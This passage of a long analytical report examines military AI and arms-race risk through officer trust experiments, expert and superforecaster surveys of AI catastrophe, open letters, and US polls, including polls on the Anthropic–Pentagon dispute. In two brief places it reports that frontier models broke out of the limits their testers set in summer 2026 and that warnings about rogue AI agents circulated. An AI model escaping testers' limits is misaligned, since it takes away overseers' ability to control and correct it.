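The officers were more willing to support battlefield AI under machine oversight than to trust it. Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept forms of warfare that go against their preferences. If so, an army could adopt weapons that its officers doubt, as people who worry about arms races expect. But the experiment measured the gap between trust and support, not the reason for it.

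Lushenko (2026) reported the other experiment in *AI, trust, and the war room*. Officers rated nine imaginary AI systems, whose descriptions varied at random in nine ways, including how autonomous and precise the system was, how many civilians it killed, and which other country had adopted it. According to Lushenko's *Trust but Verify*, from the Modern War Institute, nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, and they weren't a representative sample of the military.

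On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. It was lowest, at 0.47, for systems that caused the most civilian deaths. Officers trusted systems more under international regulation than under no regulation. Since 0.5 is the neutral point on this scale, officers on average leaned slightly toward trusting even the fully autonomous systems, although Lushenko concludes that they are skeptical of AI. He also applies the results to strategic decisions, but the scenarios described Army forces using a new technology in a large war, not leaders taking advice in a crisis.

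The two experiments' findings on competition seem to conflict, but both can be true. In the later experiment, telling officers that China or Russia had adopted a system made no clear difference to how much they trusted it. In the earlier one, officers trusted AI more if they believed that other countries' adoption of it compels the United States to follow. News about a rival may not change anyone's opinion of whether a weapon works, while people who already like the technology may be readier to believe that their country needs it. Neither experiment tested whether fear of a rival makes officers want to field AI sooner, a question that matters more for an arms race.

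Younger people in the military may be less cautious. Lushenko gave his survey to nearly 500 trainee officers at American universities in November 2023. He reports for the Modern War Institute that they trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially if these contributed a lot to the mission.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured how future officers use AI advice rather than asking how they feel about it. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger from nine countries who had attended university.

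When the AI contradicted their first answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9% for the public. Those cases include ones where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. Cadets also paid more attention to whether the system had been thoroughly tested. These results are encouraging for anyone who fears automation bias, and Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain them.

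The comparison has weaknesses. The public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made most people familiar with AI, and the cadets may differ from other young people in ways unrelated to their training. Identifying pictures of aircraft for a small amount of course credit is very different from deciding whether a missile warning is real. The experiment also couldn't test whether cadets would overlook a danger because the AI hadn't raised an alarm.

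Cadets rejected correct AI advice about as often as the public did, in about 44% of cases compared with 45%, although some people may have been confident in their own answers. Rejecting correct advice can also be deadly. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew, according to Kahn and colleagues, rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

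## What AI researchers and forecasters estimate

In late 2025, a panel of AI risk specialists put the chance of a catastrophe from competition over AI within five years at about 17%. In mid-2026, another panel of AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe from any cause by 2030 at 1% or less. The two panels may disagree less than it appears, because they were judging very different disasters.

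### The MIT and University of Queensland study

The 17% comes from a Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. In this method, experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers in between. The 272 experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and November, they saw charts of the group's answers and the reasons people had written, and could change their ratings. 214 experts finished all three rounds.

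Repeating the questions can clear up misunderstandings, and anonymity keeps famous experts from dominating. But experts may move their answers toward the group's average simply because it is the average, so agreement in the last round doesn't mean they reached the same view independently.

Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so 15 points on the top level meant a 15% chance of catastrophe. The top level started at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to something like democracy. The experts assigned points once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which nobody adds new precautions against AI risks, and again for a scenario in which companies and governments take practical, affordable precautions.

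Under business as usual, the average estimated chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the results for the two risks closest to military competition and the risk with the highest figure.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% range for the average | With affordable precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or hacking | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
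| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

The experts' estimate for competition was less than half as high with affordable precautions in place. Saeri and colleagues warn that they can't tell whether this is because the experts think rivalry is fairly easy to control. The experts may also have been thinking mainly of companies. One expert proposed that AI developers jointly own an insurance company and use it to police each other, but was less certain about what could work between countries.

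The researchers published five comments on competition, none of which mentions armed forces. One expert worried about geopolitical tensions, while another blamed competition between companies for a chatbot that had discussed suicide with a teenager. The clearest comment about military competition was about a different risk, governments' failure to regulate AI. Its author gave that failure a 40% chance of a catastrophic outcome, partly because states might secretly develop autonomous weapons that end up threatening people far from any battlefield.

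The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is also a poor measure of the risk of war. It covers criminals who write malware as well as states that build autonomous or nuclear weapons. One expert wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already do far more than $20 billion of damage a year, and treated $20 billion a year as the catastrophic level, apparently by spreading $100 billion over five years. Anyone who read the scale this way could give a very high probability without expecting any deaths. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions", which a reader could easily mistake for the probability of millions of deaths.

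The five-level scale may have pushed the estimates up. Someone with no idea what to expect might put 20 points on each level, giving catastrophe a 20% chance. Even with precautions, the estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks, including AI that exposes people to toxic content. One expert called a catastrophe from toxic content alone unlikely but gave it a small probability just in case. If many people did the same, their caution could account for much of that 5%.

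### Why adding the percentages doesn't work

The percentages can't be added up to get the total chance of an AI catastrophe, because the 18 risks at 10% or more would alone come to at least 180%. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the experts mostly had the same few disasters in mind under different headings, the total could be little more than the 21.5% for the highest single risk.

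The headings overlap. If two rival countries rushed AI air defenses into service without enough testing, one system misfired, and the war that followed killed two million people, that single catastrophe could count under competition, weapons and unreliable AI. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) repeats the researchers' warning that, because of this overlap, the figures should not be combined.

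The experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about. Of the 272, 68 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, so the averages describe different groups of people. The researchers didn't directly ask each expert for the chance of at least one AI catastrophe, so the answers don't give the total risk.

### Forecasts of a smaller disaster and a much larger one

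The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The median expert estimated a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Superforecasters put the chance at 70% and the public at 35%.

The forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, to cause such an event. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, ahead of transportation accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The ranking shows that forecasters take military AI seriously as a source of disasters, but it doesn't show how many of them expect a war between great powers, because a single strike on the wrong apartment building could kill 50 people.

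The timing estimates can be roughly compared with the Delphi study. The institute's experts gave a 25% chance of such an event by 2031, or about 16% overall if that figure is conditional on the event happening by 2050. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave 21.5% to dangerous capabilities alone, although their threshold was a million deaths rather than 50. Their estimate may still be this high partly because the financial threshold was the same in both studies. The Delphi panel could also count harms to privacy or democracy, and its figures are means, while the institute reports medians.

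The institute's experts gave much lower probabilities when it asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and at 1% and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. In their written answers, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to provoke protective laws before anything this deadly could happen.

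The experts also gave a median estimate of 15% for a catastrophe this large from any cause by 2100, assuming rapid AI progress, and the typical expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Some argued that AI is becoming part of so many things that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Any nuclear war in 2060, for example, would probably involve AI in some way. The institute describes the catastrophes in its question both as "AI-related" and as "directly caused by AI". If a president launched missiles because of a false AI warning, the war would clearly be AI-related, but forecasters might disagree about whether AI directly caused it.

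### Earlier surveys

The institute had used the same death threshold in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in different threats to humanity. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. They could win money for accuracy and persuasive arguments.

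The organizers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for questions about the distant future they rewarded people who correctly predicted what other participants would say. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but it rewards knowledge of other people's opinions rather than of the future.

| Who answered | Year | Assumption about AI progress | Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 |
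|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | None | 2.13% |
| AI experts | 2022 | None | 12% |
| AI experts | 2026 | Slow | 2% |
| AI experts | 2026 | Rapid | 10% |

AI advanced a great deal between the two surveys, but the experts' estimates were no higher in 2026 than in 2022. The institute asked different people, and its current panel draws on a wider range of AI experts than the tournament did, so the results don't show that individual experts became less worried.

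In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and gave AI a lower chance. But they thought AI was about ten times more likely than nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. The tournament treated AI and nuclear weapons as separate threats, so it is unclear which category forecasters used for a nuclear war started by AI.

A year later, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. This is the survey in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. It is still the largest of its kind, but it measured opinion in the fall of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. Its question also covered advanced AI in general, so a researcher who answered 5% could have been thinking of a company's runaway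 AI system rather than anything military.

### How past forecasts have turned out

The tournament's questions about 2100 will stay open for a long time, but it also included short-term questions on subjects such as AI benchmarks, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. By mid-2025, researchers knew the answers to 38 of its 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so their record so far gives little reason to prefer either the 2% or the 12% estimate.

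Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The superforecasters put the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts put it at 8.6%. Two companies' systems did so in July 2025.

The institute's current panel has also expected slower progress than the heads of AI companies, who have warned of imminent superintelligence. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the panel, the great majority of forecasts were far more conservative than those warnings.

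The tournament's forecasters underestimated AI progress, so there is reason to give more weight to the estimates that assume rapid progress. In the institute's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, which already seems too modest. But the forecasters didn't necessarily underestimate AI's dangers too, and nobody can score forecasts of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. A more capable AI system might be easier to misuse but also better at catching a false alarm.

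The Delphi study ended in November 2025 and the institute's poll in June 2026, both before that summer's incidents in which frontier models broke out of the limits set by their testers. The same experts might give higher estimates today.

### Why the groups disagree

People who already worry about AI are more likely to study its risks and to answer surveys about them. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The rest of the panel came mostly from the researchers' networks or nominated themselves. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that treats threats to humanity's survival as a priority.

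The experts' average therefore partly reflects who took part. The worried experts could still be right, since someone might join such a movement because the evidence for the danger convinced them.

Superforecasters tend to begin with base rates, or how often similar things have happened before. Neither world war killed a tenth of humanity, so a catastrophe of that size starts with a low probability. An accident or attack that kills 50 people is far more common, which may be why superforecasters gave the smaller event a higher chance than the experts did. Base rates are a weak guide here because history has no examples of machines more capable than people. The estimates also depend on which past events forecasters compare AI to. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, wrote that many of the others saw recent progress as another round of the hype that had led to disappointment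 before.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI spent weeks trying to find out why. The worried participants gave a median 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.12%. Neither group moved much toward the other. For a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, however, the worried group gave 40% and the skeptics 30%. The skeptics apparently agreed that AI could be very dangerous, but expected the danger to come much later.

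Expertise in AI may also matter less here than it seems, because whether a race leads to war depends on how generals and presidents behave in a crisis, which most AI researchers have never studied. MIT describes the Delphi panel as including professors, AI safety researchers, and risk managers from banks and other large companies. Only 12 of the 227 experts who named their type of employer worked for a government. A specialist in nuclear crises might know more about the later steps toward a war, but much less about what AI will be able to do.

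Many members of the public seem to expect smaller effects from AI than experts do, good or bad, so their lower estimate for the smaller disaster shouldn't be taken as enthusiasm for AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 72.7% of experts but only 48.6% of the public thought AI would make people better at solving problems.

### Percentages and odds

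The wording of a question can change estimates by far more than these groups differ from each other. When researchers working on the 2022 tournament asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When the researchers asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, the median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. The examples of probabilities that people saw may also have caused part of the drop.

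A likely reason is that few people have a precise belief about something so unlikely and remote. When asked for a percentage, people choose a whole number that feels small, such as 1% or 5%. Odds make it easier to give a tiny answer, especially when the question includes examples of very rare events. Neither result shows what the public really thinks, and the lower one isn't necessarily closer to the truth.

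The wording of a question can affect experts' estimates too. AI Impacts asked some researchers about the chance of human extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, twice the 5% for such an outcome from AI of any kind. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Describing a military race step by step before asking about a catastrophe might raise survey answers in the same way.

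In a forecasting tournament that economist Ezra Karger helped run, experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger called these numbers very large and cautioned that researchers don't yet know how to get reliable forecasts of such events.

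The format should matter less when people consider an event fairly likely. Someone who thinks there is a 62% chance of a disaster that kills 50 people can express that as a percentage or as odds of about 3 in 5. Small figures deserve the most suspicion, including many of the estimates for catastrophe and extinction.

### Open letters

Researchers have also expressed their views in open letters, from a 2015 letter on autonomous weapons to *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. Such letters are evidence of what signatories will publicly support, which is usually a policy rather than a forecast.

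The 2015 letter made the most direct claim about an arms race, warning that a global one would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it, along with public figures such as the physicist Stephen Hawking. Because AI weapons need no rare materials, the signers expected them to become cheap and to reach terrorists and dictators. They called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that people don't meaningfully control.

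The catastrophe described in that letter was assassination and mass killing with cheap machines, not superintelligence or accidental nuclear war. The signers also expected such weapons to be feasible within years rather than decades, and the war in Ukraine has largely confirmed this. It is harder to say whether an arms race led to these weapons, since Russia and Ukraine would have had good reasons to build better drones anyway.

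The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement concerned a different technology, superintelligence. It called for a ban that would remain until there was scientific agreement on safety and strong public support for lifting it. The short text listed national security risks and human extinction among its concerns, but it blamed the ambitions of leading AI companies and didn't mention a race between states. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

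Signing a letter shows that someone agrees with it enough to be publicly associated with it, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is. One signer might expect superintelligence to kill everyone, while another might put the chance at 1% and consider that far too high. A third might care mostly about jobs. The number of signatures is also weak evidence of what the whole field thinks, because nobody records how many researchers read a letter and decided not to sign, or why.

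People's positions can change too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the 2015 letter. In February 2025 he co-wrote the post introducing Google's new AI principles, which dropped the company's promise not to build AI for weapons. This doesn't strictly contradict the letter, since an AI weapon can remain under human control. But a count of the 2015 signatures would still include him, whatever he now thinks about the race the letter warned of.

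## What Americans fear and how much they want to stay ahead

In the Forecasting Research Institute's poll, the public thought an AI disaster less likely than experts did. But when pollsters ask about worry instead of probability, most Americans say they are worried, and large majorities want AI companies to be more careful. Support for caution is less certain when a question brings up the possibility of a rival getting ahead.

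### How worried Americans are

In September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% "very concerned" and 35% "somewhat concerned"), according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The poll followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, but the warnings don't seem to have changed what people think of AI in general. In September, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in the March edition, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

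Quinnipiac also asked which danger concerned people more, and 52% of Americans chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The share who fear autonomous AI could be higher than 33%, because someone can have both fears and still think misuse is the bigger danger, as many of the practitioners in IST's survey did. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in the same month that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The 52% doesn't show how many Americans fear an arms race, because misuse could also mean a terrorist's virus or spying by the US government, as well as a foreign army's drones.

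Americans' answers to questions about extinction from AI vary widely with the wording. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a September Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (The Argument, 2026) reports that only 27% of registered voters called extinction because of AI "likely" in a poll from late May and early June. These results are compatible, since someone who puts the chance at 5% might call it a real possibility but wouldn't call it likely.

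### Why so few call AI a top issue

In The Argument's poll, voters who expected AI to wipe out humanity were apparently hardly more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue. Only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter thought extinction was likely but didn't rank AI that highly, while about 2% thought extinction was likely and did. So roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two, compared with between 5 and 6% of everyone else. These shares are approximate because of rounding.

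The title's claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. Some might rank AI third, behind prices and health care. Others may think the danger is decades away or that no politician could prevent it. Some probably agreed that extinction was likely without having a firm belief about it, as the earlier results with percentages and odds suggest.

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will stay theoretical until voters see AI affecting their own lives. He compares it to abortion, where polls didn't show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. If he is right, the 6% could rise quickly after a serious accident. That figure may already be out of date, because the poll ended before the summer's incidents with frontier models. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's June survey of 1,007 likely voters,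 found that 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue.

AI looks much more urgent when a pollster asks about it alone. Voters can call many problems urgent but can name only two as top issues. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a May poll for Fox News in which 77% of voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters also wanted new regulations. Neither result shows that AI would decide anyone's vote.

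### Who Americans think is ahead

About three times as many Americans think China leads in AI as think the United States does. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 36% said China was more advanced, 12% said the United States was, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% weren't sure (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026).

Most experts would disagree with the 36%, since China's best models are close behind American ones. The public's view dates back to at least 2018. In a survey that year that asked about each country separately, 53% of respondents rated China's AI research above average or best in the world, compared with 46% for American research.

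Pew also asked how important it is for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Some 43% said it was extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. Neither question was about weapons. The published wording refers only to "developing artificial intelligence" (Pew Research Center, 2026), so respondents could have been thinking of chatbots, jobs or drones.

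In Pew's data, the groups most likely to think China is ahead in AI are the least eager for the United States to lead. An arms race, by contrast, requires people who think their rival is ahead and want to catch up.

| Group | China is ahead | US leadership is extremely or very important |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 43% | 34% |
| Republicans | 30% | 54% |
| Women | 41% | 36% |
| Men | 31% | 50% |

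Group averages can hide differences between individuals, so Democrats who believe China is ahead might care more about leading than other Democrats do. Still, believing that China is ahead clearly isn't enough to make someone want to race.

Competing with China also ranks fairly low among the things Americans want their government to do about AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them.

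### What changes when another country goes first

The clearest evidence that foreign rivals affect Americans' views comes from a poll about AI weapons. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 39% supported the United States developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for use in conflicts with other countries, and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, 53% were in favor and 32% were opposed.

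Opponents of the weapons outnumbered supporters by nine points, but when the question mentioned a rival, supporters led by 21 points. The share who strongly supported the weapons rose by 13 points to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*. The headline names China, but Gallup's account of the question refers to "other nations."

These answers resemble the security dilemma. About one American in seven would support autonomous weapons only if another country went first, as North would in the earlier example. If these people believed a rival was already building the weapons, their support would create a majority for building them too, whether or not the belief was true.

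The large effect of mentioning a rival is odd, because 87% of respondents in the same survey already thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. Perhaps many of them had cyberattacks in mind, or didn't think about foreign weapons until the question mentioned them. Or going second may feel more like self-defense. Gallup's results can't separate these explanations, and they don't show whether the effect would last once people heard arguments against the weapons.

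A rival seems to matter less when the question is about research. In February 2026, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults about AI-controlled weapons for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy the weapons and 49% wanted it to research them without deploying them, so 70% accepted at least research. When another question gave defense against enemies as one reason for research, nearly the same share, 71%, agreed. Americans may accept research without thinking of an enemy, but many seem to need that reason before they accept building a weapon for use.

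### Caution and the fear of falling behind

Several pollsters have asked Americans to choose between safety and speed in AI development generally. Caution usually wins by a wide margin, but a Politico poll in September 2026 found people split. The table gives the choices as the pollsters or news reports describe them.

Fox News interviewed 1,001 registered voters for its December 2025 poll, which Balara (2025) reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, as Swartz (2026) describes in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

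| Poll | Cautious choice | Alternative or cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 (Balara) | A careful approach, to manage potential risks to the US | "rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China" | About 8 in 10 chose caution and 2 in 10 speed |
| Change Research, April 2026 (Swartz) | Stricter AI rules | Possibly losing the lead to China | A majority chose stricter rules |
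| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% chose standards and 8% no regulation |
| Politico, September 2026 (Goddard) | Slowing down to reduce the risk | "potentially fall behind" | Split |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Independent safety standards for AI companies | "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% in favor and 9% opposed |

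The Fox and Politico questions both bring in foreign competition. Fox offered two approaches, each with its own benefit, so a voter who thought the United States would stay ahead anyway could choose caution without feeling that they were giving anything up. Politico asked whether it was "acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind", which presented falling behind as a possible result of caution. Quinnipiac's question also included a drawback, but only slower development, which wouldn't put anyone behind if everyone slowed down.

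This can't be the whole explanation, because Change Research's question also involved a trade-off and still produced a majority for stricter rules. Voters may respond differently to rules than to a slowdown because it is easier to believe that strict rules would leave the American lead intact. Politics may also matter. President Trump has opposed a slowdown because he fears China would gain from it, according to Fortune, and Politico found that his voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead.

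Many people may also see the choice between safety and the lead as a false one. In a March 2025 survey that Swartz also describes, a majority of voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development. A majority also wanted stricter rules at home, even if those rules made American companies less competitive. Like the practitioners who chose a "balanced" approach, most voters seem to want both, and will say which they would give up only when a pollster makes them choose.

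Support for caution also depends on which alternatives a poll offers, even when the question doesn't mention a rival. When the AI Policy Institute asked about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over mandatory standards. Most people who seemed to support the ban wanted some form of control but would have preferred a milder one.

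The same problem affects polls about a pause. In October 2025, just under two-thirds of adults in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until someone proves it is safe. The institute was then campaigning for a ban on superintelligence. A year later, Quinnipiac gave people four options for the pace of AI development. Only 30% chose to stop building powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47% chose to slow down. The surveys' wording also differed, but the separate "slow down" option probably explains much of the difference in results.

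The AI Policy Institute's 78% deserves some caution too. The option for standards would require companies to prevent their AI from helping to create bioweapons or escaping human control, while the option without regulation would make users responsible for anything illegal. Few people would find the second option attractive. The institute also recruited respondents from online panels that people choose to join. Neither problem is likely to have created the majority for standards, but the exact margin of 78% to 8% means little.

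None of these questions was about the armed forces. Someone who wants OpenAI to slow down might still want the Pentagon to field AI weapons as fast as China does.

### An early experiment on arms race messages

An experiment that gives randomly chosen groups different messages can show exactly which words change people's answers, which comparing polls from different months and companies can't do. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment with 2,000 American adults in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT's release.

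All participants read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions in systems for uses such as autonomous weapons and surveillance. A quarter read nothing more. Another quarter also read a nationalist argument that the United States should invest more to stay ahead, with a quote from a leaked memo comparing China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.

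The other two groups read that a race could lead both countries to deploy military AI they didn't fully understand, risking "rapid, automated escalation involving cyber and nuclear weapons". This is one of the few times researchers have shown the public almost every step by which competition could lead to catastrophe. For one group, the passage ended with Elon Musk calling national competition over AI the most likely cause of a third world war. For the other, it ended with Stephen Hawking warning that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, but could also do good if managed properly.

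Participants then said how much they agreed with investing more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race", and with working hard to cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages". These percentages come from the answer tables in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Topline questionnaire*.

| Message after the introduction | Agreed with more military AI | Disagreed with more military AI | Agreed with cooperation |
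|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| War risks, quoting Musk | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| War risks, quoting Hawking | 50% | 13% | 51% |

Only the message quoting Musk had a clear effect, and only on support for military AI. The share of people who agreed fell by about three percentage points, from 49% to 46%. Zhang and Dafoe write that the message reduced agreement "by 27%", which makes the effect sound much larger.

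The 27% probably refers to the average strength of agreement, which participants rated from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Excluding "I don't know" answers, the average was about 0.62 without a further message and 0.43 with the Musk message. That is a fall of roughly 30%, but less than 0.2 points on a scale that spans four points. Zhang and Dafoe describe the effect as slight in their summary.

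Even this effect might be partly chance. Three messages and two policies allowed six comparisons, and only one showed a difference. The message quoting Hawking included the same description of accidental war but had no noticeable effect. Either Musk's remark about a world war made the difference, or Hawking's hopeful ending canceled the effect of the description, or the small difference between the groups was mostly chance.

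The experiment also doesn't show that talk of an arms race is harmless, because everyone, including the people who received no further message, had already read that a race was beginning. To measure the effect of mentioning the race, researchers would need another group that read nothing about China. Gallup's result suggests that the first mention of a rival could matter more than any later argument.

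Zhang and Dafoe's most lasting finding may be that people don't see military investment and cooperation as opposites. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so whether someone wanted to cooperate with China barely predicted whether they wanted more military AI. When each policy came with a drawback, neither had a clear majority, and Politico's poll found a similar split eight years later.

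Participants who wanted cooperation didn't necessarily expect it. When Zhang and Dafoe asked how likely the two countries were to cooperate on banning lethal autonomous weapons, 37% put the chance below 40% and 23% put it above 60%.

### Polls during the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

Early in 2026, the Pentagon demanded wider use of Anthropic's models, and the company refused to allow them in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute led to several polls on what the armed forces should be allowed to do with AI. Neither these polls nor Jungherr and colleagues' nine-country survey, which included Americans, measured how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was.

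In ITIF's February 25 poll, 56% of adults had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute, and 12% had heard "a lot". Most people were therefore reacting to what the pollster had just told them, which makes the wording and the sponsor especially important.

ITIF paid for its poll. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants safeguards on AI, commissioned a Morning Consult poll in early March. The group's president had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate how the Pentagon had treated Anthropic. Change Research polled 1,541 registered voters that month and named no client. Quinnipiac University ran its own poll.

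The two sponsored polls found very similar support for human control over killing. In ITIF's poll, 79% said a person should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) reports that 75% in the advocacy group's poll wanted such decisions to involve "meaningful human judgment". The advocacy group's question was easier to agree with because the alternative was leaving the decision entirely to AI. A military might claim to meet both standards even if it gave an officer only two seconds to approve each strike.

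Americans are more divided about AI that helps to choose targets. In March, Quinnipiac University asked, "Do you support or oppose the military using AI to select military targets?" Of those polled, 51% were opposed and 36% were in favor. The question left out whether a person would approve the attack. Some opponents may have imagined a drone that kills on its own, while others may object even to software like Maven, which leaves the decision to people. Opinion on using AI for military surveillance was almost even, with 45% in favor and 44% opposed.

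Answers about who should set the limits also depended on the options offered. ITIF found that 53% thought AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as autonomous weapons, while 29% thought they should have to give the military full access. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports that when a similar question included a compromise between the company and the military, 42% said the company should decide, 23% chose the compromise, and 17% said the military should be able to use the technology regardless. Some of the apparent support for each side evidently came from people who preferred a compromise.

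When Change Research described the dispute itself to voters, 47% sided with Anthropic, 31% sided with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and 21% were unsure. But in Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the people who lead AI companies. When ITIF asked whom people trusted most with decisions about AI, the top choice, an independent scientific or ethics board, got only 22%. The military and AI companies each got 14%.

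### Party, age and sex

Most Democrats and Republicans agree on the broad principle that humans should keep control of AI. In ITIF's poll, 81% of each party wanted a person to make the final decision about lethal force. The AI Policy Institute found that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The political scientist Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center calls the lack of polarization over AI "particularly striking" because the parties disagree about almost everything else.

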